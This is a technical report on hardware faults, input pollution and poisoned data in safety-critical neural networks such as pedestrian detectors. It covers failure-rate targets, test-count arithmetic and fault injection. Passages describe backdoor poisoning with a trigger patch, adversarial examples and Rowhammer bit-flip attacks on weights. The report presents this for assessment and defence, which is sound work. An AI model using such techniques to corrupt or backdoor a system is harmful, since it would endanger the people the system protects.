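# Deep networks in safety-critical use: hardware faults, polluted inputs and poisoned data

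## What can go wrong in a deployed network, and the terms for it

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Carmakers use such networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to read scans. These uses are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can kill, injure or do serious damage. The network depends on things its designers do not fully control. Its chip may have defects or wear out, its camera may point into fog, and somebody may tamper with its inputs, its memory or the data it learned from.

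Researchers usually study these threats by adding a specified disturbance to a fixed set of test examples and measuring the accuracy that remains, which is called benchmark robustness. The people who approve a car or scanner need to know its operational reliability, the probability that the system does its job without failure under the conditions in which people use it. How well benchmark robustness predicts operational reliability is a hard question, and stating it precisely requires some terminology.

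### How a network computes and how a chip stores it

A network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes numbers xᵢ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number wᵢ, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In a pedestrian detector, the first layer receives pixel values and the last layer produces scores, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian" at one spot in the image.

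Training sets the network's weights. A computer repeatedly runs the network on many labelled images, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the mismatch. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, a survey by Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), describes training as typically done on cloud servers, often a third party's, and inference as done on the device itself. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the chip computes new activations for every image. A wrong activation therefore tends to affect only the image being processed, whereas a wrong weight keeps distorting results until it is rewritten.

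The chip stores each number as a row of bits. Training commonly uses 32-bit floating point, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the scale) and 23 for the digits. Chips in cars and other devices often use 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127 and need a quarter of the memory. *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a book chapter by Hanif, Khalid and colleagues, analyses an example chip that multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations in a grid of 256 × 256 small arithmetic units.

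How much damage one flipped bit can do depends heavily on the number format. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in 32-bit floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006. An 8-bit integer format limits the error. If the integer 64 stands for 0.5, the worst single flip gives −64, or −0.5, though that may still be enough to spoil an output.

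### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), is the usual reference for the difference. A fault is the original defect or disturbance. An error is the wrong value it produces inside the system. A failure is wrong behaviour that can be observed from outside. If a particle strikes a pedestrian detector's memory and alters a weight, the strike is the fault, the altered weight is the error, and the failure occurs when the detector misses a pedestrian as a result.

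The chain then repeats one level up. In the car as a whole, the missed pedestrian is a fault in one component, and the car may still brake because its radar detected the person. A failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the system includes.

Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the system may overwrite the wrong value, never use it, or have spare parts that make up for it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Special Session - Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, add reasons specific to neural networks: activation functions, pooling (which condenses a group of neighbouring values into one) and outputs that depend only on which score ranks highest. If a flipped bit lowers the pedestrian score from 0.93 to 0.91, the car still brakes. The dangerous errors change the output without raising an alarm. When hardware is the source, engineers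 call this silent data corruption.

Faults also differ in how long they last. Shafique and colleagues divide them into three kinds. Transient faults cause a temporary error but leave the chip undamaged. Intermittent faults come and go. Permanent faults, such as a bit stuck at 0, remain, and the main remedy is to replace the part. Avižienis and colleagues instead use "intermittent" for both transient physical faults and software bugs that engineers cannot reliably reproduce, so fault rates from two sources may not cover the same faults. This report uses the three-way division.

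Error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs many soft errors, the temporary bit changes that particle strikes cause, before they reach the network. It stores a few check bits with each word of data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. *Constructing an Error Correcting Code* (Phelps, 2006) explains the method. Each data bit is assigned its own pattern of 0s and 1s. The memory computes the check bits by combining the patterns of all the data bits that are 1, using exclusive-or, which is binary addition without carrying. When it reads the word back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one data bit has flipped, the difference equals that bit's pattern, so the memory can identify the bit and flip it back. To detect double flips too, the designer uses only patterns with an odd number of 1s. Combining two of these gives a pattern with an even number of 1s, which matches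 no single bit, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair. Three flips give an odd number again, and the difference may match the pattern of a correct bit, which the memory then flips by mistake.

In *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, Buch (2023), of the memory maker Micron, calculates how often this happens in car memory. Eight check bits allow 2⁸ = 256 possible differences between the stored and recomputed check bits. One of them means "no error" and 72 mean "one flipped bit", one for each of the 64 data bits and 8 check bits. An arbitrary error of many flips produces one of those 73 results with probability 73/256, about 28.5%, so the code detects only about 71.5% of such errors. For one recent 64-gigabit chip, Buch attributes about 30% of the failure rate to multi-bit errors and addressing errors, where the chip reads the wrong location, and concludes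 that this common scheme alone falls short of what car safety requires.

### One pedestrian detector from factory to road

Suppose the detector runs on a chip behind a car's windscreen. Process variation, the small physical differences that arise in manufacture, makes some circuits slower than others. In heat or after years of ageing, a slow circuit may not finish a calculation before the next step needs the result. These timing errors tend to be intermittent. A worse flaw leaves a bit permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Shafique and colleagues also describe the hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit that an untrusted manufacturer adds to the chip and that can lie idle until something triggers it.

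Anyone who can add images to the street scenes used to train the network can poison the data by planting examples that change what the network learns. One form of poisoning installs a backdoor. For example, the attacker might add pictures of people carrying a yellow square and label them as empty road. The trained network then detects ordinary pedestrians but misses those with the square, and a test set without yellow squares does not reveal the fault. Shafique and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks to spare capacity in the network. In their account, a trained network contains dormant neurons whose weights are too small to affect normal outputs, and these neurons can learn the extra rule.

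Once a car is on the road, particle strikes can flip bits in its chips. A fast proton from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from impurities in the chip's packaging, deposits charge in a circuit, and a bit flips if the charge exceeds a threshold. As circuits shrink, one strike can flip several bits of the same word, which simple error-correcting codes (ECC) handle badly.

Camera images can also cause mistakes without any fault in the chip. Fog blurs the image, the sensor adds noise, and the brightness, contrast or viewing angle may differ from anything in the training images. Shafique and colleagues attribute the resulting mistakes to poor generalisation, where some inputs lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a slight natural change moves them across it.

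An attacker can deliberately push an input across the same boundary. In the textbook version, the attacker uses the network's parameters to calculate a change δ to the image x such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x), where f now stands for the whole network. The attacker keeps the size of δ below a limit ε so that nobody notices the change. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Some attacks are visible, such as one cited by Shafique and colleagues in which patches of noise hid a person from an object detector.

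The last kind of attack targets the memory of the running car. Repeatedly accessing one row of a modern memory chip can disturb bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker who can run code on the machine may use it to change chosen bits of the weights, which is called a bit-flip attack. *RAPID-DNN*, a 2026 paper on running networks on unreliable small devices, also lists voltage glitches and electromagnetic interference as methods for such attacks.

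### Accident, attack and what a measurement can mean

Engineers who work on hardware reliability began the habit of treating these threats together. Hanif, Khalid and colleagues (2018) presented *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, a four-page paper on both the reliability and the security of deep networks, at IOLTS, a symposium on testing electronics while they run. The symposium's *Final Technical Program* (2018) justifies the pairing on the grounds that "security attacks are often fault-based". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) presented *Building Robust Machine Learning Systems* on the same theme at the Design Automation Conference, and a 2021 survey by Shafique and colleagues, with the same main title as the 2018 paper, covered it at length. Before these papers, Avižienis and colleagues had already placed natural and malicious faults in one scheme, which treats an attack as a malicious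 fault from outside.

Shafique and colleagues divide robustness into security, which covers attacks (poisoning, adversarial examples and bit flips caused by an attacker), and reliability, which covers problems that arise without an attacker (particle strikes, process variation and fog). They write of an attacker "polluting inputs" and call natural disturbance "environmental noise". Below, "input pollution" means any change to an input before the network reads it, whether or not an attacker causes it. They also call a network reliable only if changing conditions leave its output, parameters and behaviour all unchanged. Taken literally, that makes a network unreliable as soon as one weight bit flips, even if it still finds every pedestrian. Operational reliability is the probability that a network does its job, so it allows for harmless errors.

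The same physical mechanism can cause both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Rowhammer began as a reliability defect, and attackers later exploited it. Avižienis and colleagues describe an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that break its security; a hot summer might cause the same errors.

Random disturbances have rates, so engineers can calculate how often they will do harm. Buch describes how engineers who seek certification under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, assign a failure rate to each block of a memory chip. The rate is measured in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Suppose a detector has 10 million 8-bit weights, or 80 million bits, and flipping any one of 80 of those bits would make it miss a pedestrian. If every bit is equally likely to flip, one random flip in a million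 does harm. At one flip per thousand hours, that is one harmful flip per billion hours.

An attacker who knows the 80 bits needs to flip only one of them, so the rate of cosmic rays and the one-in-a-million figure are irrelevant to such an attack. Error-correcting memory also offers less protection than its 71.5% detection rate suggests, because that rate is an average over all multi-bit patterns, and an attacker who can choose the pattern will choose one of the 28.5% that go undetected.

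Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, state the contrast for inputs. Let ℓ be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output F(x) departs from the correct answer y. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss, the average of ℓ(F(x), y) over the inputs that occur. Training against an attacker minimises the average of

max ℓ(F(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε,

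which is the loss after the worst permitted change to each input. The limit ε is the tester's choice, and nothing obliges a real attacker to respect it. A worst-case score therefore says how the network fares if an attack of that size comes. How often attacks will come is a separate matter, on which the test is silent. Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus in 2004 on how to measure dependability and security, and listed unified measures among the tasks for the future. Research on hardware faults still runs on two tracks, and *RAPID-DNN* observes that the attack studies aim at generating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, with robustness to faults in normal running left to others.

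A network that is robust to one kind of fault may not be robust to another. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, a 2018 paper, treats adversarial examples as one more type of fault and proposes a common measure, the amount of information a network still transmits under an attack of given strength. But it concludes that networks may have some inherent tolerance to internal faults and still lack it for faulty inputs.

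Specialists in fault tolerance also distinguish hardware faults from noisy inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that input noise, natural or adversarial, generally leaves the weights and neurons intact, while a hardware fault can corrupt the weights, the intermediate activations or the arithmetic itself, as well as the inputs. They accept that methods against input noise can guide protection against hardware faults to some extent, but expect the benefit to be limited. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, a 2021 paper that deals mainly with bit errors in the weights, also treats these separately from corrupted inputs. However, it notes that early work built fault-tolerant networks by methods similar to adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into the training data. Methods may therefore carry over between the two problems even when robustness scores do not.

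Some evidence suggests that adversarial training can reduce fault tolerance. Duddu and colleagues found that ordinary noise during training improved fault tolerance and that adversarial training lowered it, but they measured it indirectly, using the gap between accuracy on training data and on test data as a proxy. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested the effect directly on a small three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. With no faults, the adversarially trained version still classified 91% of strongly attacked images correctly. They then set growing shares of its weights to zero, and beyond 20% its accuracy on clean images fell noticeably faster than that of a normally trained network. At 40%, its accuracy averaged 70% over five runs with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the outcome depended heavily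 on which weights failed. Faults on that scale are also far beyond what stray particles would cause in a car. The result is best read as a reason not to assume that robustness to attacks carries over to hardware faults, and it gives no usable estimate of how much fault tolerance is lost.

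## Setting a failure target and counting the tests it needs

Whoever approves the pedestrian detector needs a failure target before choosing any tests. Safety engineers already have such targets for cars, aircraft and industrial plant. Most of these targets cover only certain kinds of failure, usually not misread images, yet people often quote them as if a network should meet them.

### What the existing targets cover

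ISO 26262, the car standard for which Buch's memory failure rates were worked out, sorts hazards into four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A table from the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) limits random hardware failures to at most 100 FIT for levels B and C, and at most 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour) for level D. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes this failure rate as an average over the working life of the equipment. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance Magazine, takes 9,500 hours as a typical life for car electronics. Over that time, the level D limit allows about 95 failures in a fleet of a million cars.

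The table has two more limits for level D. Faults that would cause harm on their own, with nothing to catch them, may make up at most 1% of the hardware failure rate. Hidden faults that cause harm only in combination with another fault may make up at most 10% of the remainder. According to Infineon, another chipmaker, a manufacturer can comply without calculating the per-hour figure, because it belongs to one of two alternative methods in the 2018 edition.

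None of this covers a detector that has learned badly. Design mistakes are called systematic failures, and manufacturers manage them through a rigorous development process and leave them out of the hardware calculation (Rajaram, 2020). The scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Product development at the hardware level* also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken, so a detector could miss one pedestrian in ten in fog and still be well within 10 FIT.

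*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter target from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators derived it roughly, starting from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributing a tenth of those to the aircraft's own systems, which gives 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided by 100. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and the allowance for the whole aircraft is larger. Software gets a design assurance level instead of a failure rate, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorous the development must be.

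IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics and the basis for ISO 26262, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and two sets of limits for them.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Probability of failing when needed (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
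| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Steering is in continuous use, so a rate per hour suits it. An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years, so what matters is whether it works when needed. Here too, the figures cover random hardware failures, and developers address software errors through their development process. No standard requires applying the hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour to a network's misreadings, but doing so is reasonable, because a collision harms a pedestrian just as much whether a bad weight or a bad transistor caused it.

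### Rules for learned components in late 2026

For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, in which a system works as designed but is still not good enough, such as a camera blinded by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components, including their training data and the evidence for their safety. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Neither document sets a general failure rate, so the manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion and has to defend it.

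Aviation is further from a settled rule. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the working group's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to assurance level C. The 10⁻⁹ target applies to level A functions, which the first issue will therefore not cover. It also excludes information security, including deliberate attacks. The slides gave June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

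Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why ordinary software assurance does not suit neural networks. Software testers check that their tests have exercised every part of the code. In a neural network, nearly every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage without showing that the network has been well tested. The paper also reports a disagreement about the draft standard, which the FAA worries emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input. So far it has agreed on a method for approving one modest case at level D, a small network by Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

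The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In a conference paper, also in September, EASA (2026) said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Taken literally, this keeps the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failures whether or not a network is involved.

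The EU's AI Act is broader and vaguer. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The text of the article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate, but it gives no numerical target. The technical standards meant to define "appropriate" are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as a reason for amending the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, including medical devices.

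A network that reads scans will therefore usually fall under Article 15 from August 2028. Cars and aircraft are on a separate list in the Act. Only a few provisions apply directly to products on that list, and the requirements have to come through the sector's own rules, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains for machinery. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

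As of late 2026, a developer can find a target failure rate for the chip, but only a list of duties for the network. The developer has to propose a failure rate for the network and then show that the network meets it.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a system fails with some unknown probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

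(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, the chance of running n tests with no failures would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three. The rule also works for time. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the bound on λ is 3/t. Asking for 99% confidence raises the 3 to 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, so the programme must be more than 50% longer to support the same bound.

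The rule also requires the trials to come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. The network must stay the same throughout, because if the developer retrains it halfway, the earlier trials were, strictly speaking, of a different system.

### From test images to hours of driving

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If every wrong frame counted as a failure, a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would allow 10⁻⁸ / 108,000, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per frame. If a detector made no mistakes on a test set of 50,000 images, which is better than real networks manage on hard test sets, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per frame. That bound is about 650 million times higher than the target allows, and a detector with that error rate would get six or seven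 frames wrong every hour.

Proving the target directly takes 3/10⁻⁸, or 3 × 10⁸, hours of driving without a failure. One car driving day and night would need about 34,000 years. Ten thousand cars would need about 3.4 years, and their software would have to stay the same throughout. The aviation target requires ten times as many hours.

The comparison is too strict because one wrong frame rarely causes a failure. The camera captures the same pedestrian in dozens of frames, software tracks the person across frames, and the radar may help. If only one wrong frame in a million led to an accident, the allowable error rate would rise to about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per frame. A flawless run on 50,000 images would still fall short by a factor of about 650.

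Errors in consecutive frames are correlated, because the frames show the same person in the same coat and the same fog, and whatever fooled the network in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Treating the frames as independent would therefore be a mistake. It would imply that a detector that misses 1% of frames has a probability of only 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, of missing a person in ten consecutive frames. The correlation also reduces the number of independent trials in the test set. If the 50,000 images are consecutive video frames, they cover 28 minutes of driving. If they contain 200 different pedestrians, the number of independent trials is closer to 200, and the bound on missing a pedestrian is 3/200, or 1.5%.

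Counting encounters instead of hours can also make the task easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs to brake hard for a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour then allows one miss in 10,000 such emergencies. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 staged or simulated emergencies without a miss, which is a lot but feasible, provided they resemble real ones. Counting encounters does not help with braking for a pedestrian who is not there, which can happen at any moment on any road, so testing for that still takes 3 × 10⁸ hours.

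### Why very low rates escape testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli had already done the same arithmetic for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and found that the testing would take far too long. They then examined two alternatives. The first was to use statistical models to extrapolate from a program's falling failure rate as its faults are repaired, but this also needed far too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote. Reliability calculations for this method assume that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish this at such low failure rates.

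Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what someone should believe after a test. An assessor who starts with no opinion treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of surviving a further s hours at t/(t + s). So after 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 10,000 is only 50%. No feasible test can make an assessor strongly confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour unless they were nearly that confident at the start.

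Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers. The figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to a rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

### What prior evidence and system design can add

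The usual response is to accept this arithmetic but argue that tests need not supply all the evidence. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) first set a target for the whole system. They suggest, for example, that it should be at least as safe overall as the human or conventional system it replaces. They then trace which combinations of events could lead to an accident and derive a requirement for each component. For a classifier, this is a limit on the probability of misclassifying a random input. Evidence about the network, such as how it responds to small changes around known inputs, can provide a starting belief about its reliability, which is then updated with road test results using Bayesian statistics.

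How much this saves depends on what the earlier evidence has ruled out. If an assessor gives equal odds to failure rates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ per hour and has excluded all others, about 29,000 failure-free hours raise the probability of the lower rate to 95%. If the alternative is 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁴, reaching 95% takes some 33 million hours. Tests of reasonable length can expose a bad system, but they can hardly distinguish a good one from one that is ten times worse, so that distinction has to rest on the prior evidence. A mathematical proof may sometimes provide such evidence for conventional software, but it is hard to see what would provide it for a network whose requirements exist mainly as labelled images.

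Adding a second sensor can help more visibly. Suppose the limit is again one miss in 10,000 emergencies, and the car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects the person. If each sensor misses one person in 100, independently of the other, both miss the same person once in 10,000 emergencies. Testing each sensor to the one-in-100 standard takes only 300 trials without a miss, instead of 30,000. But if the radar misses a tenth of the people whom the camera misses, perhaps because small children are hard for both to detect, the combined rate is one in 1,000, ten times the limit. To check independence by testing alone, an engineer would need to see the radar succeed in 300 cases where the camera had failed. At one camera failure per 100 emergencies, that takes 30,000 emergencies, as many as testing the whole system directly.

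Butler and Finelli's objection applies here on a small scale, but the radar is still useful. There are physical reasons to expect fog to blind a camera and leave a radar nearly unaffected, whereas there are no such reasons to expect two programs written from the same specification to fail separately. Aviation regulators are still cautious, however. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. An assessor who does give credit for the radar should ask what rate of simultaneous sensor failure was used in the safety argument and what evidence supports it.

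## Measuring the effect of random hardware faults

The limit of 10 FIT for level D applies to failures, and most bit flips in a network never cause one. To compare a network with the limit, an engineer needs to know how often bits flip in the chip and what share of those flips cause failures. That share depends on which bit flips, where in the network the affected number is, and how later layers change the error.

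### What a flipped bit does to a number

Flipping a single bit can turn the weight 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ because of how 32-bit floating point stores exponents. The format adds 127 to each exponent so the stored value is never negative. The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Flipping the lowest bit gives 127 and doubles the weight. The six bits in between are 1s, so flipping any of them makes the weight smaller.

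*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flips in the exponent. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 to 7, starting with the lowest, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 there, and trained weights are nearly always in this range, so a single flip can make almost any weight enormous. If the weight's magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip fills the exponent with 1s, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation.

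Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) calculates the average change for integers that represent values from −B to B. A flip in the top bit changes the value by B, a flip in the next bit by B/2, and so on. The root-mean-square change over all eight bits is B/√6, or about 0.41B, so if a designer can halve the range without losing accuracy, the typical error also halves. Using 16 bits lowers the root-mean-square change to B/√12 but doubles the number of bits that can flip, so the two effects cancel.

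Integer networks are still vulnerable to some bit flips. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) studied a network that assigns each pixel of a driving scene to a class such as road, vegetation or sky. In the network's 8-bit version, flips in the weights had little effect. The harm came from flips in the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its total, because the usual conversion to 8 bits leaves biases at 32 bits.

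### How the error spreads or disappears

Suppose a fault has given a weight a magnitude of 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the chip multiplies it by an activation of 0, the product is 0 and the error disappears. Zeros are common because ReLU, the most widely used activation function, replaces every negative number with 0. If the activation is positive, the neuron's total becomes enormous and takes the weight's sign. ReLU changes a negative total to 0, so that neuron outputs nothing, but it passes a positive total on unchanged. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of neighbouring values, then selects the faulty value. Average pooling over four values divides it by four, which makes no practical difference to a number of that size. A weight of NaN ("not a number") is worse still, because zero times NaN is NaN, and so is any sum that contains it.

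Normalisation layers, which rescale activations, can worsen or reduce the effect of a fault. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both set during training. In the driving network the variance was usually well below 1, so the division enlarged the faulty value and often pushed it to infinity. The stored scale factors of these layers were the network's most sensitive parameters.

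Transformers, the networks behind language models, mostly recompute the normalization scale from the current values. If a fault turns one of 1,000 activations of about 1 into a million, their root mean square rises to about 31,600. Dividing by this reduces the faulty value to about 32, which later layers can handle, but it also shrinks the other 999 to about 0.00003, so the information they carried is nearly lost.

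How widely an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, each weight contributes to every position of one output channel. With a 56 × 56 output, a single wrong weight can disturb 3,136 values. A single wrong activation affects only the output positions computed while the grid covers it, but it does so in every output channel. With a 3 × 3 grid and 64 output channels, it can disturb 576 values.

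Huang and colleagues argue that errors in a deep network stay, on average, the same size relative to the activations as they pass through the layers. If each neuron sums m products, and the weights and activations behave like independent random numbers centred on zero, then each layer multiplies the variance of both the activations and the errors by m·var(w), so their ratio stays constant. In two image classifiers with one flip per million bits, the measured ratio stayed within a narrow range from layer to layer. The argument suits 8-bit integers, whose errors are bounded, but its assumptions fail when a floating-point weight reaches 10³⁸.

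No later layer can absorb an error in the last layer. The driving network ends with six biases, one for each class. Flipping the top exponent bit of a bias makes the network assign every pixel to that class if the bias is positive, and no pixels if it is negative. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used the signs of the six biases and the frequency of each class to predict that such a flip would change the predicted class of 37% of pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

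### Injecting faults in software

That measurement came from fault injection, which means deliberately putting errors into a running network. The engineer runs the network on test inputs and saves the outputs, then flips a randomly chosen bit, runs the same inputs again, compares the results, restores the bit and repeats. The driving study made 155,000 injections, 1,550 in each of 100 groups of parameters, and tested each on ten images. A first round had shown that the low bits hardly mattered, so the main campaign covered only the top 12 of the 32 bits. The study scored faults by the share of pixels that changed class, so a changed pixel at the edge of a cloud counted as much as one inside a pedestrian. Someone assessing the pedestrian detector would need to count missed pedestrians instead.

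In 2017, Guanpeng Li and colleagues presented an influential early study, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, at the supercomputing conference SC. They simulated soft errors in chips designed for neural networks. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, resilience depended on the number format, the values themselves, the type of layer and how often the chip reuses a value, since an error in that value recurs with each use.

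Later studies have not always agreed on how many flipped bits a network can tolerate. Huang and colleagues cite one in which accuracy collapses when one bit in ten million is flipped, and another in which it holds until the rate reaches one in 100,000. They consider both results correct and attribute the difference to how each study converted its numbers to integers. An assessor therefore cannot apply an error tolerance published for one network and number format to another.

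In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) review the work on inference and report one finding that random bit flips degrade language models more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models are no more resilient.

Software can flip bits only in the numbers it can reach, such as weights and activations, but a particle may strike the circuits that schedule the work or corrupt several results at once. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), software injectors rely on hypothetical patterns of corruption. That study used three million simulator-hours to simulate a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) down to its logic gates, and derived statistics on how many bits flip together and how errors line up across groups of threads that run in step. A compromise is to flip bits inside individual GPU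 instructions, as Altenbernd and colleagues did. This method is fast enough for training experiments and lets the error travel through the real calculation, but the experimenter still chooses the faults.

### How many injections are enough

To estimate the share of flips that do harm, within a margin e and at 95% confidence, an engineer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

injections, where p is the true share. Since p is unknown, the safe choice is 0.5, which makes n largest. A margin of one percentage point then takes 0.9604/0.0001, or about 9,600 injections, and the size of the network barely affects the answer. The driving study accepted a margin of 2.5 points, which explains its 1,550 injections per group.

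A margin of error of one percentage point is fine when the share is around 34%, but it is too coarse to measure rare, fatal bits. Even if none of the 9,600 injections were fatal, the fatal share could still be as high as 3/9,600, or 0.031%, by the rule of three. In a network with 100 million bits, that would be about 31,000 fatal bits.

In the detector discussed earlier, a fault in any of 80 of the 80 million bits would make the car miss a pedestrian. The chance that 9,600 random injections hit any of those 80 bits is below 1%, and a 95% chance takes three million injections. At 20 seconds each, enough for 1,000 images at the simulation speed that Huang and colleagues assume, three million injections take nearly two years on one machine or a week on 100. This is feasible, and it can be made faster because the effect of each integer bit follows from its position. Huang and colleagues inject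 only into the top bits and scale the results, and with other shortcuts they cut the time for one task about 128-fold.

The harmful share becomes a failure rate through a simple product:

failures per hour = flips per bit per hour × number of bits × harmful share

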